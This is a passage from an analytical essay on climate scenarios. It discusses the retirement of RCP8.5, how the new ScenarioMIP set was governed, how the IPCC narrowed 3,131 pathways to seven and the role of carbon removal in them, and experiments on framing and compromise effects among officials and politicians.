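The previous round had a second high scenario, SSP3-7.0, set in a world of rival regions. In the new paper, van Vuuren and colleagues name only SSP5-8.5 when they call the old high emissions implausible, and they don't mention SSP3-7.0. Pielke nevertheless counts SSP3-7.0 among the scenarios they called implausible.

Pielke's reading is still a reasonable inference. The designers wanted High to be "as high as plausible", and the final version has about three quarters of the carbon dioxide of SSP3-7.0. Warming in 2100 is 3.3°C under High, against 3.7°C under SSP3-7.0. If nothing above High is plausible, SSP3-7.0 isn't either. But Van Vuuren and colleagues also acknowledge that futures outside their range might be possible, which weakens that argument. The new High scenario still uses the SSP3 storyline, in an updated version.

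### Did the outlook change, or was the pathway never plausible?

Scientists who worked on the new set mostly attribute the pathway's withdrawal to events since it was created. Chris Smith, one of them, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 wasn't implausible in 2010 and that the world had since made it implausible by curbing emissions. Andrew King, another co-author, gives the same reason in the headline of his article for The Conversation, *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (King, 2026): "because action is making a difference".

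Liebreich takes the opposite view in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*. He argues that RCP8.5 should have been abandoned before it was published, because in 2006 China set an energy efficiency target that soon ended the rapid growth of its coal power. On his account, the scenario's retirement corrects an old mistake and isn't evidence of progress.

The two sides are partly using different standards. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped design several generations of scenarios, says RCP8.5 was always a low-probability, high-risk case. A scenario can be unlikely but still plausible, and a modeller in 2011 could fairly have described RCP8.5 that way, after coal use had grown by nearly half in a decade. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's point about coal reserves is harder to answer, because a physical shortage of coal would have ruled the pathway out from the start, whatever governments did later.

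Hausfather and colleagues estimate that RCP8.5 is 1.7°C warmer in 2100 than the April version of Medium, which reaches 2.8°C. The no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's latest database average about 3.5°C, so they attribute 0.7°C of the gap to progress in policy and technology. The other 1.0°C is the difference between an average no-policy scenario and RCP8.5, which was chosen from the top of the range. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline therefore makes the progress look more than twice as large.

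The 3.5°C figure is the weak point, because it averages a pool of scenarios that isn't a statistical sample. Hausfather and colleagues accept that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, and defend the average only as a better choice than the top of the range. Before the Paris Agreement, though, the International Energy Agency also projected 3.5°C, and Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses national policies, projected 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's figure has since fallen to 2.6°C, which would put the progress at about 1.0°C. Both explanations are therefore probably right in part, and how much each accounts for depends on which no-policy future one picks.

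The new top scenario's lower emissions are less reassuring for officials than they first appear, because emissions are only one source of uncertainty. The scenario, High, has a central estimate of 3.3°C in 2100, but its 5–95% range runs from 2.6 to 4.4°C, since the climate may respond more or less strongly than expected. Warming also continues after 2100. *New global emission scenarios*, an explainer from van Vuuren's institution, Utrecht University, projects that under High the world will reach the old top scenario's 2100 temperature by around 2150.

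### The political reaction

On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on social media and wrote that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He presumably meant the IPCC, which had made no such admission. The IPCC replied that it doesn't own the scenarios in the new paper or those in its previous assessment. ScenarioMIP consulted the IPCC, but van Vuuren says the panel's input counted for no more than any other reviewer's.

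The mix-up has some historical basis, since the panel did write the scenarios of 1990, 1992 and 2000. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, made the same mistake as the politicians when it reported on "the IPCC's likely elimination of RCP8.5", though it noted that scientists found the idea of dropping the pathway neither new nor controversial.

Part of the administration's complaint was sound. The 2025 executive order warned that presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading, as Hausfather and Peters had argued five years earlier. In an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hausfather called it "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often read the pathway as business as usual. But the order describes the pathway being used as a "higher" warming scenario, which is close to its intended purpose.

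Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, calls the revision a normal update before a new round of modelling and says the political account of it is in bad faith. Hausfather and colleagues find it ironic that the president is attacking high-emissions scenarios while his government rolls back climate policy, because the new High scenario describes such a rollback. On the other side, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* welcomes the change and blames the old pathway for misinforming "numerous costly climate-themed regulations". Both sides treat the choice of top scenario as important for policy, but neither has measured how many decisions a lower one would have changed.

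### Who picked the new set

The work began with a workshop in Reading, England, in June 2023, which about 40 scientists attended in person and another 40 online. ScenarioMIP's steering committee, which Utrecht University reports was formed through an open call, had 14 members that July (CMIP, 2023) and later grew to about 20. An advisory group of around 80 people reviewed a draft in late 2023, and scientists and other users could comment on another in May 2024. The journal then ran its own public review. In February 2025 the scientific committee of the World Climate Research Programme, CMIP's parent body, endorsed the scenarios (CMIP, 2025).

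Pielke, in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, argues that this isn't enough for scenarios used in national climate assessments, sea-level planning and central banks' stress tests. He found no published terms of reference for the committee, no standard declarations of interest and no opportunity for public comment. He is wrong about public comment, given the open reviews. Official advisory bodies in the United States and Europe commonly have to follow rules on the other two. Pielke also quotes CMIP's own panel asking in 2025 for "more consistent and granular governance".

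He also compared 64 people who wrote the new paper or created its dataset with those who wrote 13 papers that set out the RCPs in 2011 and the SSPs in 2014 and 2017. Of the 64, 21 had worked on at least one of the earlier papers, and five, including two of ScenarioMIP's three co-chairs, had worked on all three frameworks. Sixteen of the dataset's 29 creators belong to either IIASA in Austria or the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany.

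The count shows that a few people and institutions have had a say in one scenario set after another. If they share a blind spot, it could pass from each set to the next without anyone noticing. But Pielke alleges no wrongdoing, and the count couldn't establish any, because it doesn't show who proposed which scenario or whose objections prevailed. It also has no baseline for how much overlap to expect. Pielke estimates that perhaps 200 people worldwide do this kind of modelling, so a good deal of overlap is hard to avoid, and two thirds of the 64 don't appear on any of the earlier papers. Continuity didn't protect the old pathway, either. Keywan Riahi, the first author of the 2011 paper on RCP8.5, is also an author of the 2026 paper that calls emissions that high implausible.

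The choice of model runs may deserve more attention than the list of scenario names. According to ScenarioMIP (2026), several of the seven participating modelling teams produced versions of each scenario, and the group then selected one version as the marker. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that each marker accurately represents its scenario's description, and leave the details to later papers.

The seven markers come from seven different models. If each marker had been equally likely to come from any of the seven teams, independently of the others, the chance of this would be about 1 in 163. So the selectors probably wanted to spread the markers across the teams, as the SRES team did in 1998. This keeps any one model from dominating the set, as REMIND dominated the IPCC's 2022 figures. But it also means that part of the difference between High and Medium comes from differences between GCAM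 and IMAGE, and readers who see only the markers can't tell how much.

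## Pathways that meet the temperature goals, and the futures they leave out

RCP2.6, the lowest of the four 2011 pathways, kept warming below 2°C, which made it popular with governments. It did so partly by removing carbon dioxide from the air with technology that nobody had used on a large scale. Many later pathways relied on the same method, and critics argue that this made carbon removal look unavoidable.

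### Why the cheapest route removes carbon late

The IPCC's reports on cutting emissions mostly use models that find the cheapest way to meet a given climate target. The modeller sets the target and enters population, technology costs and limits on how fast each technology can expand. The model then finds the mix of fuels, power stations and land use that meets the target at the lowest total cost, often by applying one carbon price to the whole world. Nappo contrasts this approach with cost-benefit models, which also estimate the damage from warming to work out how much warming is worth avoiding.

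Much of the argument is about bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS. Crops or trees absorb carbon dioxide as they grow. A power station burns them, captures most of the carbon dioxide and pumps it underground, and farmers replant the land. Ideally, each round yields electricity and leaves less carbon dioxide in the air. But Riahi, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2022 report, warn that bioenergy can raise emissions, depending on its scale, how and where the crop is grown and which fuel it replaces.

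Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide that people add to the air, so a temperature target works like a budget. In pathways that limit warming to 2°C, the budget is about 890 billion tonnes from 2020 until emissions reach net zero. If the target applies only to 2100, a tonne removed in 2080 can cancel a tonne emitted in 2030. A pathway can then leave much of the work until late in the century, with the temperature passing the limit and coming back down.

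Discounting counts future costs for less than present ones, which makes it attractive to emit now and remove the carbon later. Suppose avoiding one more tonne in 2030 costs $90, about the median in the 2°C pathways, and removing a tonne in 2080 costs $300, a figure invented for this example. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the $300 counts as only $26 in 2030, so the model emits now and removes later. At 2% it counts as $111, so the model cuts emissions now. The two options cost the same at a rate of about 2.4%. Real models weigh many such choices at once, but Riahi and colleagues also report that lower discount rates bring cuts forward and reduce both carbon removal and the overshoot.

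The assumed costs then determine how much removal the model uses. In pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C, the median cost of avoiding the last tonne rises from about $220 in 2030 to $630 in 2050. At $300 a tonne, removal would be less than half the 2050 figure, so the model would use as much of it as the modeller's limits allow. Both the cost and the limits are estimates, because nobody has run BECCS on that scale. Nappo notes that recent studies still disagree about how far and how fast carbon removal could grow.

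Many of these models also optimize over the whole century at once, with each technology's future cost and performance treated as known from the start. In such a model, BECCS always works as well as assumed. A government that waits for it takes a risk that the calculation leaves out, because if the technology fails in 2060, the extra carbon dioxide will already be in the air.

### RCP2.6 and the argument over removal

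The scientists who picked the RCPs wanted the set to be useful for policy as well as scientifically sound. According to *Scenarios*, the 2022 chapter in De Pryck and Hulme's book on the IPCC, RCP2.6 became a favourite in policy negotiations because it fitted the 2°C goal, though it had to pass a scientific check before it joined the set. Including it was reasonable, since governments couldn't have seen what their goal involved from a set without it. But it meant that the standard example of meeting the goal depended on carbon removal.

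Critics of what followed included Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters in 2016, and Silke Beck and Martin Mahony in 2018. The *Scenarios* chapter summarises the argument: removal appeared in so many pathways that it seemed inescapable, which disadvantaged options that the models represented less often and that might be more realistic. Anderson has called the models "the wrong tool for the job". Critics also say these pathways helped sustain the gap between what governments promised and what they did, by suggesting that gradual cuts could be enough.

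With the usual costs and discount rates, the models produced few pathways that used little removal, so an official who read the entire pool would have formed much the same impression. The critics aren't accusing anyone of hiding such pathways, which makes this case different from that of the engineer who shows the mayor four favourable futures out of 1,000.

The choice has large consequences for land use. In the 2022 report's pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, energy crops cover about 199 million hectares in 2050, roughly the area of Mexico. The range is 56 million to 482 million hectares.

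Modellers reply that many of the limitations aren't built into the models, and that different inputs give different results. In 2018 Arnulf Grübler, who had defended SRES against Schneider, and colleagues published a pathway that meets the 1.5°C goal without BECCS by cutting energy demand. Riahi and colleagues agree that lower demand reduces dependence on carbon removal. They also find that every pathway to 2°C or below needs some removal to offset the emissions that remain after deep cuts everywhere else.

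The IPCC's 2022 report also tested pathways for over-optimism by scoring their feasibility. BECCS raised medium concern above 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide captured a year and high concern above 7 billion. According to Nappo, social and institutional obstacles came out as more serious than technological or geophysical ones.

These replies are good evidence that very heavy carbon removal follows from assumptions rather than physical necessity, and the critics would agree. The remaining dispute is whether officials ever saw enough of the alternatives, which depends on how the IPCC chose the scenarios it showed from the pool it had.

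### From 3,131 scenarios to seven

The IPCC's *Scenarios and Modelling Methods*, an annex to the 2022 report, documents the pool at each stage.

| Stage | Scenarios left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 3,131 | |
| Global, with a minimum of data | 2,266 | Mostly national and single-sector scenarios, which the panel assessed separately |
| Passed the historical check | 1,686 | 580 that didn't match recent data |
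| Given a temperature category | 1,202 | 484 that stopped before 2100 or left out important gases |
| Named as illustrative | 7 | 1,195 |

The historical check, which the panel calls vetting, had eight tests. Kikstra (2022) reports in *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways* that the panel's writing team used expert judgment to set the tests and their thresholds.

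| Quantity | Reference value | Allowed range | Scenarios that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All carbon dioxide, 2019 | 44.3 billion tonnes | ±40% | 23 |
| Carbon dioxide from energy and industry, 2019 | 37.6 billion tonnes | ±20% | 55 |
| Methane, 2019 | 379 million tonnes | ±20% | 139 |
| Change in energy and industry carbon dioxide, 2010–2020 | None | 0 to +50% | 74 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from energy, 2020 | None | 0 to 250 million tonnes | 77 |
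| Total primary energy, 2020 | 578 exajoules | ±20% | 73 |
| Nuclear electricity, 2020 | 9.77 exajoules | ±30% | 266 |
| Solar and wind electricity, 2020 | 8.51 exajoules | ±50% | 377 |

A scenario had to pass every test for which it had data. More scenarios failed the solar and wind test than any other, but another 430 couldn't fail it because they didn't report the figure it used.

All eight tests concern the recent past. The panel also checked four results for later years, but it only flagged failures to its authors. In 183 of the submitted scenarios, the energy sector captures more than 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030, at least eight times the maximum allowed for 2020, but that alone didn't exclude them. A newer screening by Rogelj, Scheifinger and colleagues adds criteria for the future, including carbon storage in 2030, 2035 and 2040, bioenergy use and food availability.

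Even vetting scenarios against the past can change the mix of futures. Among scenarios with enough data for a temperature category, vetting removed 39% of those that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot (63 of 160), but only 17% of those in the main 2°C category (63 of 374). Some older scenarios had steep emissions cuts starting in 2015, which never happened. Vetting also removed 24 of the 28 scenarios from a study of how the discount rate affects carbon removal, so the pool lost most of one direct test of the critics' argument.

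The requirement to run until 2100 favoured long-range models. Of the 484 scenarios that passed vetting but got no temperature category, 305 came from one project on carbon pricing and the economic effects of national pledges. The International Energy Agency's *Net Zero by 2050* scenario also got no category. The panel could still use these scenarios elsewhere in its report, but an official who looked only at the 1,202 scenarios with a category would miss a good deal of work on the near term.

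The stricter historical check for the illustrative pathways narrowed most of the allowed ranges, for example from ±50% to ±25% for solar and wind. The panel based its choice on four themes: how ambitious climate policy is, which strategy it uses, when action starts and whether it comes with broader development policies. It wrote a short narrative for each pathway, then looked for a matching scenario, drawing on a range of models.

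| Illustrative pathway | Model | Scenarios from the same study or project among the 1,202 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use of renewables | REMIND-MAgPIE | 8 |
| Low energy demand | MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM | 1 |
| Extensive carbon removal | COFFEE | 591 |
| Sustainable development | REMIND-MAgPIE | 8 |
| Gradual strengthening of policy | WITCH | 41 |
| Reference: current policies | GCAM | 24 |
| Reference: moderate action | IMAGE | 591 |

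The low-demand pathway comes from a study by Grübler and colleagues. It was one of 1,202 scenarios, and the panel chose it as one of the five main pathways. Readers were therefore far more likely to see an alternative to heavy removal than if the panel had picked scenarios at random. This is the best answer to the charge that the report made removal look inescapable. It also shows how much freedom the selectors had, since the themes determined what officials saw and the number of scenarios of each kind in the pool hardly mattered.

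The pathway for extensive removal is an odd choice in some ways. Its name in the database ends in "lowBECCS", which suggests that its modellers restricted the technology that critics worry about most. Its warming also doesn't fall back below 1.5°C until shortly after 2100. The panel's definitions therefore put it in the 2°C category, but IPCC authors placed it with the pathways that return to 1.5°C after a high overshoot, because it behaves like them.

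### Why a share of the pathways isn't a probability

Of the 1,202 scenarios, 97 (8%) limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. The IPCC rules out reading that share as a probability. The shares that users counted from the SRES scenarios were not probabilities either.

One reason is that the shares reflect what researchers chose to study. A single project, ENGAGE, supplied the 591 scenarios in the table above, almost half of the total. If its organisers had set looser targets for their models, the 8% would have been lower, even if nothing in the world had changed.

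Another reason is that when a model can't meet a target, there is usually no scenario to submit. Suppose five models estimate the cost of limiting warming to 2°C at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% of world income, for an average of 3%. Limiting it to 1.5°C would cost twice as much in each model, but only the two models with the lowest estimates can reach that goal, at 2% and 4%. The average for 1.5°C is also 3%, so the stricter goal appears to cost nothing extra. The IPCC acknowledges a bias of this kind but didn't use formal methods to correct it.

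A pool like this can still support some conclusions. The 2022 report's summary for policymakers says that emissions peak "at the latest before 2025" in pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C. Nappo defends this as an argument from convergence. Many teams looked for workable routes to the goal, including routes with delayed action, and none of the routes that worked had a later peak. This argument is stronger than counting shares, but it depends on the attempts being reasonably independent, and Nappo acknowledges that the models have shared origins. Most models also report results only every five or ten years, so some of the precision of "2025" probably comes from those intervals.

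### Low growth, rival regions and who pays

About 90% of the scenarios in the 2022 assessment start from the same storyline, SSP2, a "middle of the road" world. Nappo suggests that modellers probably considered SSP2 the most plausible storyline, and that low temperatures are harder to reach in models of a world of rival regions or fossil-fuelled growth, so fewer such scenarios appear. Across the assessment's scenarios, population in 2100 clusters slightly above 9 billion, while the United Nations' 2019 median projection was nearly 11 billion.

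Nappo doesn't think this undermines the panel's main conclusions about the need for rapid cuts. It matters more to a government choosing how to make those cuts. A strategy that depends on large upfront investment and international cooperation, such as nuclear power, might be cheapest in an SSP2 world but lock the government into a bad choice in a world of regional conflict. An official can't learn this from a pool of scenarios that rarely includes such a world.

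Futures with little or no economic growth are even rarer. In the 2022 report's main projections, the world economy grows by 2.7% to 4.1% a year from 2015 to 2050, reaching two and a half to four times its original size. Growth makes emissions harder to cut. To halve its emissions, an economy that doubles in size has to cut emissions per dollar by three quarters, while one that stays the same size has to cut them by only half. Economists who favour "post-growth" policies therefore argue that the pool of scenarios leaves out a class of solutions.

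They have a point about the pool of scenarios, but the IPCC didn't reject these futures. Nappo attributes the gap to a shortage of models built on other economic theories, which take funding and expertise to develop, and notes that the open call was meant to include such models. Anyone proposing a low-growth pathway would also have to explain how poor countries would get richer.

Tejal Kanitkar and colleagues in India object that the pathways preserve large gaps in income and energy use between rich and poor regions for decades. Cost minimisation explains part of this. If avoiding a tonne costs $20 in a poor country and $60 in a rich one, the cheapest pathway makes the cut in the poor country. Modellers can fairly answer that where a cut happens and who pays are separate questions, because the rich country could pay the $20 and save $40. But few pathways include such payments. Of the 634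 vetted scenarios with immediate global action, the IPCC classified 70 as including transfers of emission permits between countries and 435 as having none. Riahi and colleagues confirm that a uniform carbon price costs poorer regions more, and that totals in dollars understate the effect on poor households.

National scenarios could have filled some of the gap, but their coverage was uneven. In the draft that the IPCC sent to governments, 198 of the 534 national and regional pathways were for Japan and 13 were for Africa.

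### Proposals for reform

Nappo proposes comparing reforms by who controls what enters the pool, how the panel draws conclusions from it, and whose policy questions those conclusions serve, but does not endorse any one reform. Nappo complains that the current system serves diplomats negotiating global goals better than governments planning for their own countries.

In 2023, Glen Peters and colleagues proposed building much of the pool from coordinated projects. Reviewers would approve each project's questions and methods before anyone submitted results, and a central body would oversee the projects. That body could require a range of models and storylines, and one project could focus on equity. But the IPCC stopped commissioning scenarios to avoid accusations of bias, and a body that decides which questions count would draw the same accusations. The proposal would still allow individual submissions,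 so the pool wouldn't be a statistical sample either.

In 2024, Anna Pirani and colleagues proposed opening the database while teams are still submitting scenarios, with researchers helping to check the entries. Teams could then see what was missing and supply it, though Nappo doubts that access alone would persuade them to. They could also see each other's submissions and adjust their own scenarios to match. Teams currently submit without seeing each other's work, which is partly why agreement between them is informative.

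The IPCC (2023) discussed similar problems at a workshop in Bangkok with 94 experts from 47 countries. Participants agreed on the need for more transparency and wider participation in developing scenarios and deciding which get priority. They also discussed using all five SSP storylines and adding regional and near-term detail. The modelling group ran out of time before agreeing on high-level recommendations, and the IPCC hasn't formally endorsed the workshop's report.

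### Did the pathways change policy?

The clearest link between scenarios and policy is the 43% emissions cut by 2030, which governments copied from the pool's median into their 2022 agreement at Sharm el-Sheikh. Nappo also describes evidence about whether pathways could reach ambitious goals as a key input to the Paris Agreement. Both examples concern international texts, which may or may not change what a country builds. Policy also influenced the choice of scenarios, since the 2°C goal was part of the reason RCP2.6 was chosen.

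The critics' larger claim, that pathways that rely heavily on carbon removal encouraged governments to put off cutting emissions, is plausible but much harder to establish. Governments had many other reasons to delay, including cost and opposition from voters and industry. Supporting the claim would require evidence that officials who saw different pathways made different decisions. The *Scenarios* chapter describes the debate over these models as lively but mostly academic.

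## Framing experiments with politicians and officials

Researchers can't rerun the 2022 climate report with different pathways to see whether governments act differently, but they can give two groups of policymakers different descriptions of the same problem and compare their decisions. Several teams have done this with officials and members of parliament, mostly by changing only the wording of a problem from 1981.

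### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students in the United States and Canada to choose between two programmes to fight a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read a "gain" version, in which the first programme would save 200 people and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme, whose outcome was certain. Another group of 155 read a "loss" version, in which 400 people would die under the first programme and the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

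Both groups faced the same choice. If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, so it's reasonable to prefer either programme, but it's inconsistent to prefer one when the question mentions survivors and the other when it mentions deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra life counts for less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of saving people, or the loss from their deaths, is the square root of their number. If the reference point is everyone dying, saving 200 people for certain has a value of 14.1 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 has a value of 8.2, so people prefer the certain option. If the reference point is nobody dying, 400 certain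 deaths are a loss of 20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is a loss of 16.3, so people prefer the gamble. The wording changes their choice by changing the reference point, and the baseline an analyst picks for measuring a policy may do the same.

A less famous problem in the same article is closer to how scenarios work. Most respondents preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. In another version, lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, and there was a 10% chance that it did. If so, one programme would certainly lose 75 lives and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same choice as before, but respondents now preferred the second programme, as they also did in a version with no such condition, where 75 deaths were certain. They reasoned as if the virus were sure to be the carrier.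 A scenario also describes what happens if some conditions hold, so an official absorbed in one may forget to allow for the chance that they won't.

### Development officials

The World Bank tested the disease problem on its own staff for its *World Development Report 2015*. *Focusing behavioural economics on development professionals*, an article from the International Growth Centre, reports that 75% chose the certain option when the options were framed as gains, and 34% when they were framed as losses.

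Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, give a fuller account that adds staff of the Department for International Development (DfID), which ran Britain's foreign aid. They invited 5,872 people to take a survey, and 2,591 answered the disease question, which now described an outbreak expected to infect 12,000 people. In the gain version, 78% of respondents chose the certain option, compared with 35% in the loss version. The gap stayed above 40 percentage points after controlling for age, sex, seniority, training and whether respondents worked on health.

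Their two versions weren't quite equivalent. In the loss version, 8,000 people will die under the certain option. In the gain version, 4,000 will be saved, but the fate of the other 8,000 is left open, and they might fall ill and recover. Banuri and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it should have made the gamble more attractive in the gain version, which would mean the true effect is larger. But a respondent could also have read "4,000 people will be saved" as a minimum, which is a good reason to take the certain option. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the gain version left out.

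### Does talking it over help?

The same survey tested how well officials read data. Some saw results for a skin cream, in which 223 users got better and 75 got worse, while 107 non-users got better and 21 got worse. The non-users did better, since 84% of them improved compared with 75% of the users, although the 223 stands out. About 65% of respondents read the numbers correctly when they were about skin cream, but only 45%, which is worse than guessing, did so when the same numbers were about the minimum wage and the incomes of the poor. Respondents also made more mistakes when the right answer conflicted with their views on inequality.

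Banuri and colleagues then tested DfID economists at a retreat. In the morning, 81 economists answered the data and disease questions alone, and in the afternoon 39 pairs answered them again after a short discussion. Accuracy on the data question rose by 12%, though some of that may be due to practice. The World Bank's *Policy professionals can’t defeat their own biases* (2018), a short summary of the project, adds that discussion also removed the economists' tendency to keep funding a failing project because they had already spent a lot on it.

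Discussion didn't reduce the framing effect. The gap between the two versions was 17 points when people answered alone and slightly larger in pairs. Banuri and colleagues suspect this is because the data question has a right answer, which one person can point out to another, while the disease question is a matter of preference.

The design of the experiment may also explain the result. With about 20 pairs per version, chance alone could easily move the gap by 15 points. Both members of each pair had also read the same version, so neither could tell the other how different the problem looks when it is described in terms of deaths instead of survivors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about discussion between people who have read different versions, which seems the more promising remedy. For scenarios, that would mean giving two officials different sets from the same pool before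 they talk.

### Members of parliament

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, put the disease problem to 154 serving politicians (82 in Belgium, 43 in Canada and 29 in Israel) and 1,557 citizens of the same countries. According to the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, support for the certain option fell from 59% in the gain version to 20% in the loss version among politicians, and from 64% to 29% among citizens.

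The citizens' answers also serve as a large replication. The effect was 42 points in Belgium, 35 in Canada and 27 in Israel, all large but smaller than the 50 points found in 1981.

A second experiment tested whether 377 politicians would favor a policy because it was the status quo. They chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. Sheffer and colleagues varied which plan they described as the existing policy. When it was the 3% plan, 69% of the politicians chose that plan, compared with about 34% when it was the other. Among citizens, the figures were 68% and about 40%.

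Keeping an existing policy can be sensible because changing it takes money and effort, so the label carries some information. But in a briefing, the analyst often decides what counts as existing policy. The International Energy Agency has to decide this when it separates "current policies" from "stated policies", and these results suggest that which one a minister takes as the starting point could affect the minister's decision.

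Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians stick to the status quo more than citizens do. The evidence for that comparison is thin. Overall, 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens chose the status quo plan, and the margins of error overlap. Most of the difference comes from Canada, where the figures were 76% and 60%, while in Belgium they were 64% and 65%. It's safer to say that politicians are about as susceptible as everyone else. (In 2018 Sheffer and colleagues published a correction, because the article had the wrong image for a chart about money already spent on a project. It doesn't affect the framing or status quo results.)

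### Economic policy

*Choice in politics* (Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken, 2015) replaced the life-and-death story with three economic problems that had the same structure: a bailout for a European Union member, a trade agreement, and jobs in an industry facing liberalisation. The 127 respondents were students and professionals, of whom just over 6% were public officials. Most of the framing effects were smaller than in the disease experiments with officials and politicians, but all went in the same direction.

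| Respondents and problem | Number | Certain option, gain version | Certain option, loss version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, disease (Tversky and Kahneman) | 307 | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| World Bank and DfID staff, disease (Banuri and colleagues) | 2,591 | 78% | 35% | 43 |
| Politicians, disease (Sheffer and colleagues) | 154 | 59% | 20% | 39 |
| Citizens, disease (Sheffer and colleagues) | 1,557 | 64% | 29% | 35 |
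| Students and professionals, disease (Kuehnhanss and colleagues) | 127 | 62% | 30% | 32 |
| The same people, bailout | 127 | 75% | 35% | 40 |
| The same people, jobs | 127 | 78% | 52% | 26 |
| The same people, trade | 127 | 70% | 51% | 19 |

Expertise did not reliably protect people from framing effects. Kuehnhanss and colleagues compared the 59 people who had at least five years of university study and some work experience with the other 68. The better-qualified group had a larger gap on the bailout (52 points versus 28) and on trade, but a smaller one on jobs. With groups this small, the differences may be mostly noise. An older review of 136 framing studies, which they cite, suggested that experts are susceptible to framing, but perhaps less than students are.

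Kuehnhanss and colleagues failed to replicate a well-known result from 1988. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had asked people to weigh inflation against jobs, giving the job figures either as employment rates (90% or 95%) or as unemployment rates (10% or 5%). The option with more jobs got 46% in the employment version and 64% in the unemployment version. Kuehnhanss and colleagues got 44% and 53%, neither clearly different from an even split. So an analyst who rewords a briefing can't count on changing the reader's choice.

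### The pull of the middle option

Research on shopping has found an effect that comes from the set of options rather than their wording. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 business students to choose among products. The more expensive televisions had better picture quality. Every student saw the $350 and $299 models, but the third model varied. In the table, the shares for the $503 and $146 models are the remainders after subtracting the shares of the other two models.

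| Third model | Chose $503 | Chose $350 | Chose $299 | Chose $146 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dearer one | 26% | 51% | 23% | |
| A cheaper one | | 43% | 48% | 9% |

When the third television was a more expensive model, students preferred the $350 television to the $299 one by more than two to one. When it was a cheaper model, they slightly preferred the $299 one. The $350 and $299 televisions were the same in both cases, but the third model changed which of them was in the middle. Across five kinds of product, options gained an average of 17.5 points from being in the middle. Simonson calls this the compromise effect.

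The third option can affect the choice even when it isn't available. Simonson offered students two calculator batteries, a 12-hour one and a 14-hour one that was more likely to corrode. He also described a third but told them they couldn't have it. When the unavailable battery made the 12-hour one the middle option, 66% of students chose the 12-hour one. When it made the 14-hour one the middle option, 40% did. This is the part of the study most like a scenario briefing, because officials also see scenarios but can't choose them.

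Simonson thought that people who are unsure what they want pick the option easiest to justify. If so, the effect should be stronger when others will judge the choice. It was stronger in a pilot study, but in the main experiment the difference averaged only 2.6 points.

Later work largely supports the effect but makes its size look less predictable. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) combined 142 experimental results and found that people choose middle options significantly more often than others. In some research designs the effect was up to three times the average size. An earlier analysis of 83 comparisons, *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), found no significant difference in the effect between undergraduates and other people. It also found that the middle option's own share is more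 likely to grow when researchers compare two sets of three, as with the televisions, than when they add a third option to a pair.

Suppose two plans each have 50% support, and someone adds a third that makes the first the middle option. Support might become 45% for the first, 35% for the second and 20% for the third. The first plan now leads the second, but it has less support than before. Cai and Pleskac, in *Where are the context effects?*, combined 23 papers with 29,538 observations and found that the middle option's gain relative to its rival is robust, while its gain in total support is weak. Adding an extreme option may therefore help a plan win a contest between several plans but do little to get it a majority.

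In *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024) ran two online experiments with 954 adults and found a robust compromise effect when products' attributes were in units that people can't easily compare. Policy options often have attributes like these, such as costs in dollars and benefits in lives or degrees. But rearranging the options on a screen can cancel or reverse such effects, according to *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023).

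How extreme an option seems also depends on how many options there are. In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people choose objectively more extreme products from larger sets, because an option looks less extreme when others are close to it. If the same is true of scenarios, a selector could make a very high or very low one look moderate by adding a few similar ones.

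That is far from certain, because participants in these experiments chose among options, mostly products, and weren't asked which of several futures they expected. The results therefore don't show that readers take the middle scenario as the most likely, which scenario developers hope to prevent by using an even number of scenarios. The effect probably carries over better when an analyst has to pick one scenario to plan around, because that is a choice among options and the middle one is easy to defend. This may be part of the reason so many researchers settled on IS92a.

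### From wording to selection

Readers of the disease problem had all the information they needed to translate one version into the other, and most apparently didn't. A selection is harder to correct for than a wording, but that doesn't mean selection must steer people even more, because framing affects how people feel about outcomes they already know about and selection determines which outcomes those are. Someone easily swayed by talk of deaths could still be good at asking what a briefing has left out.

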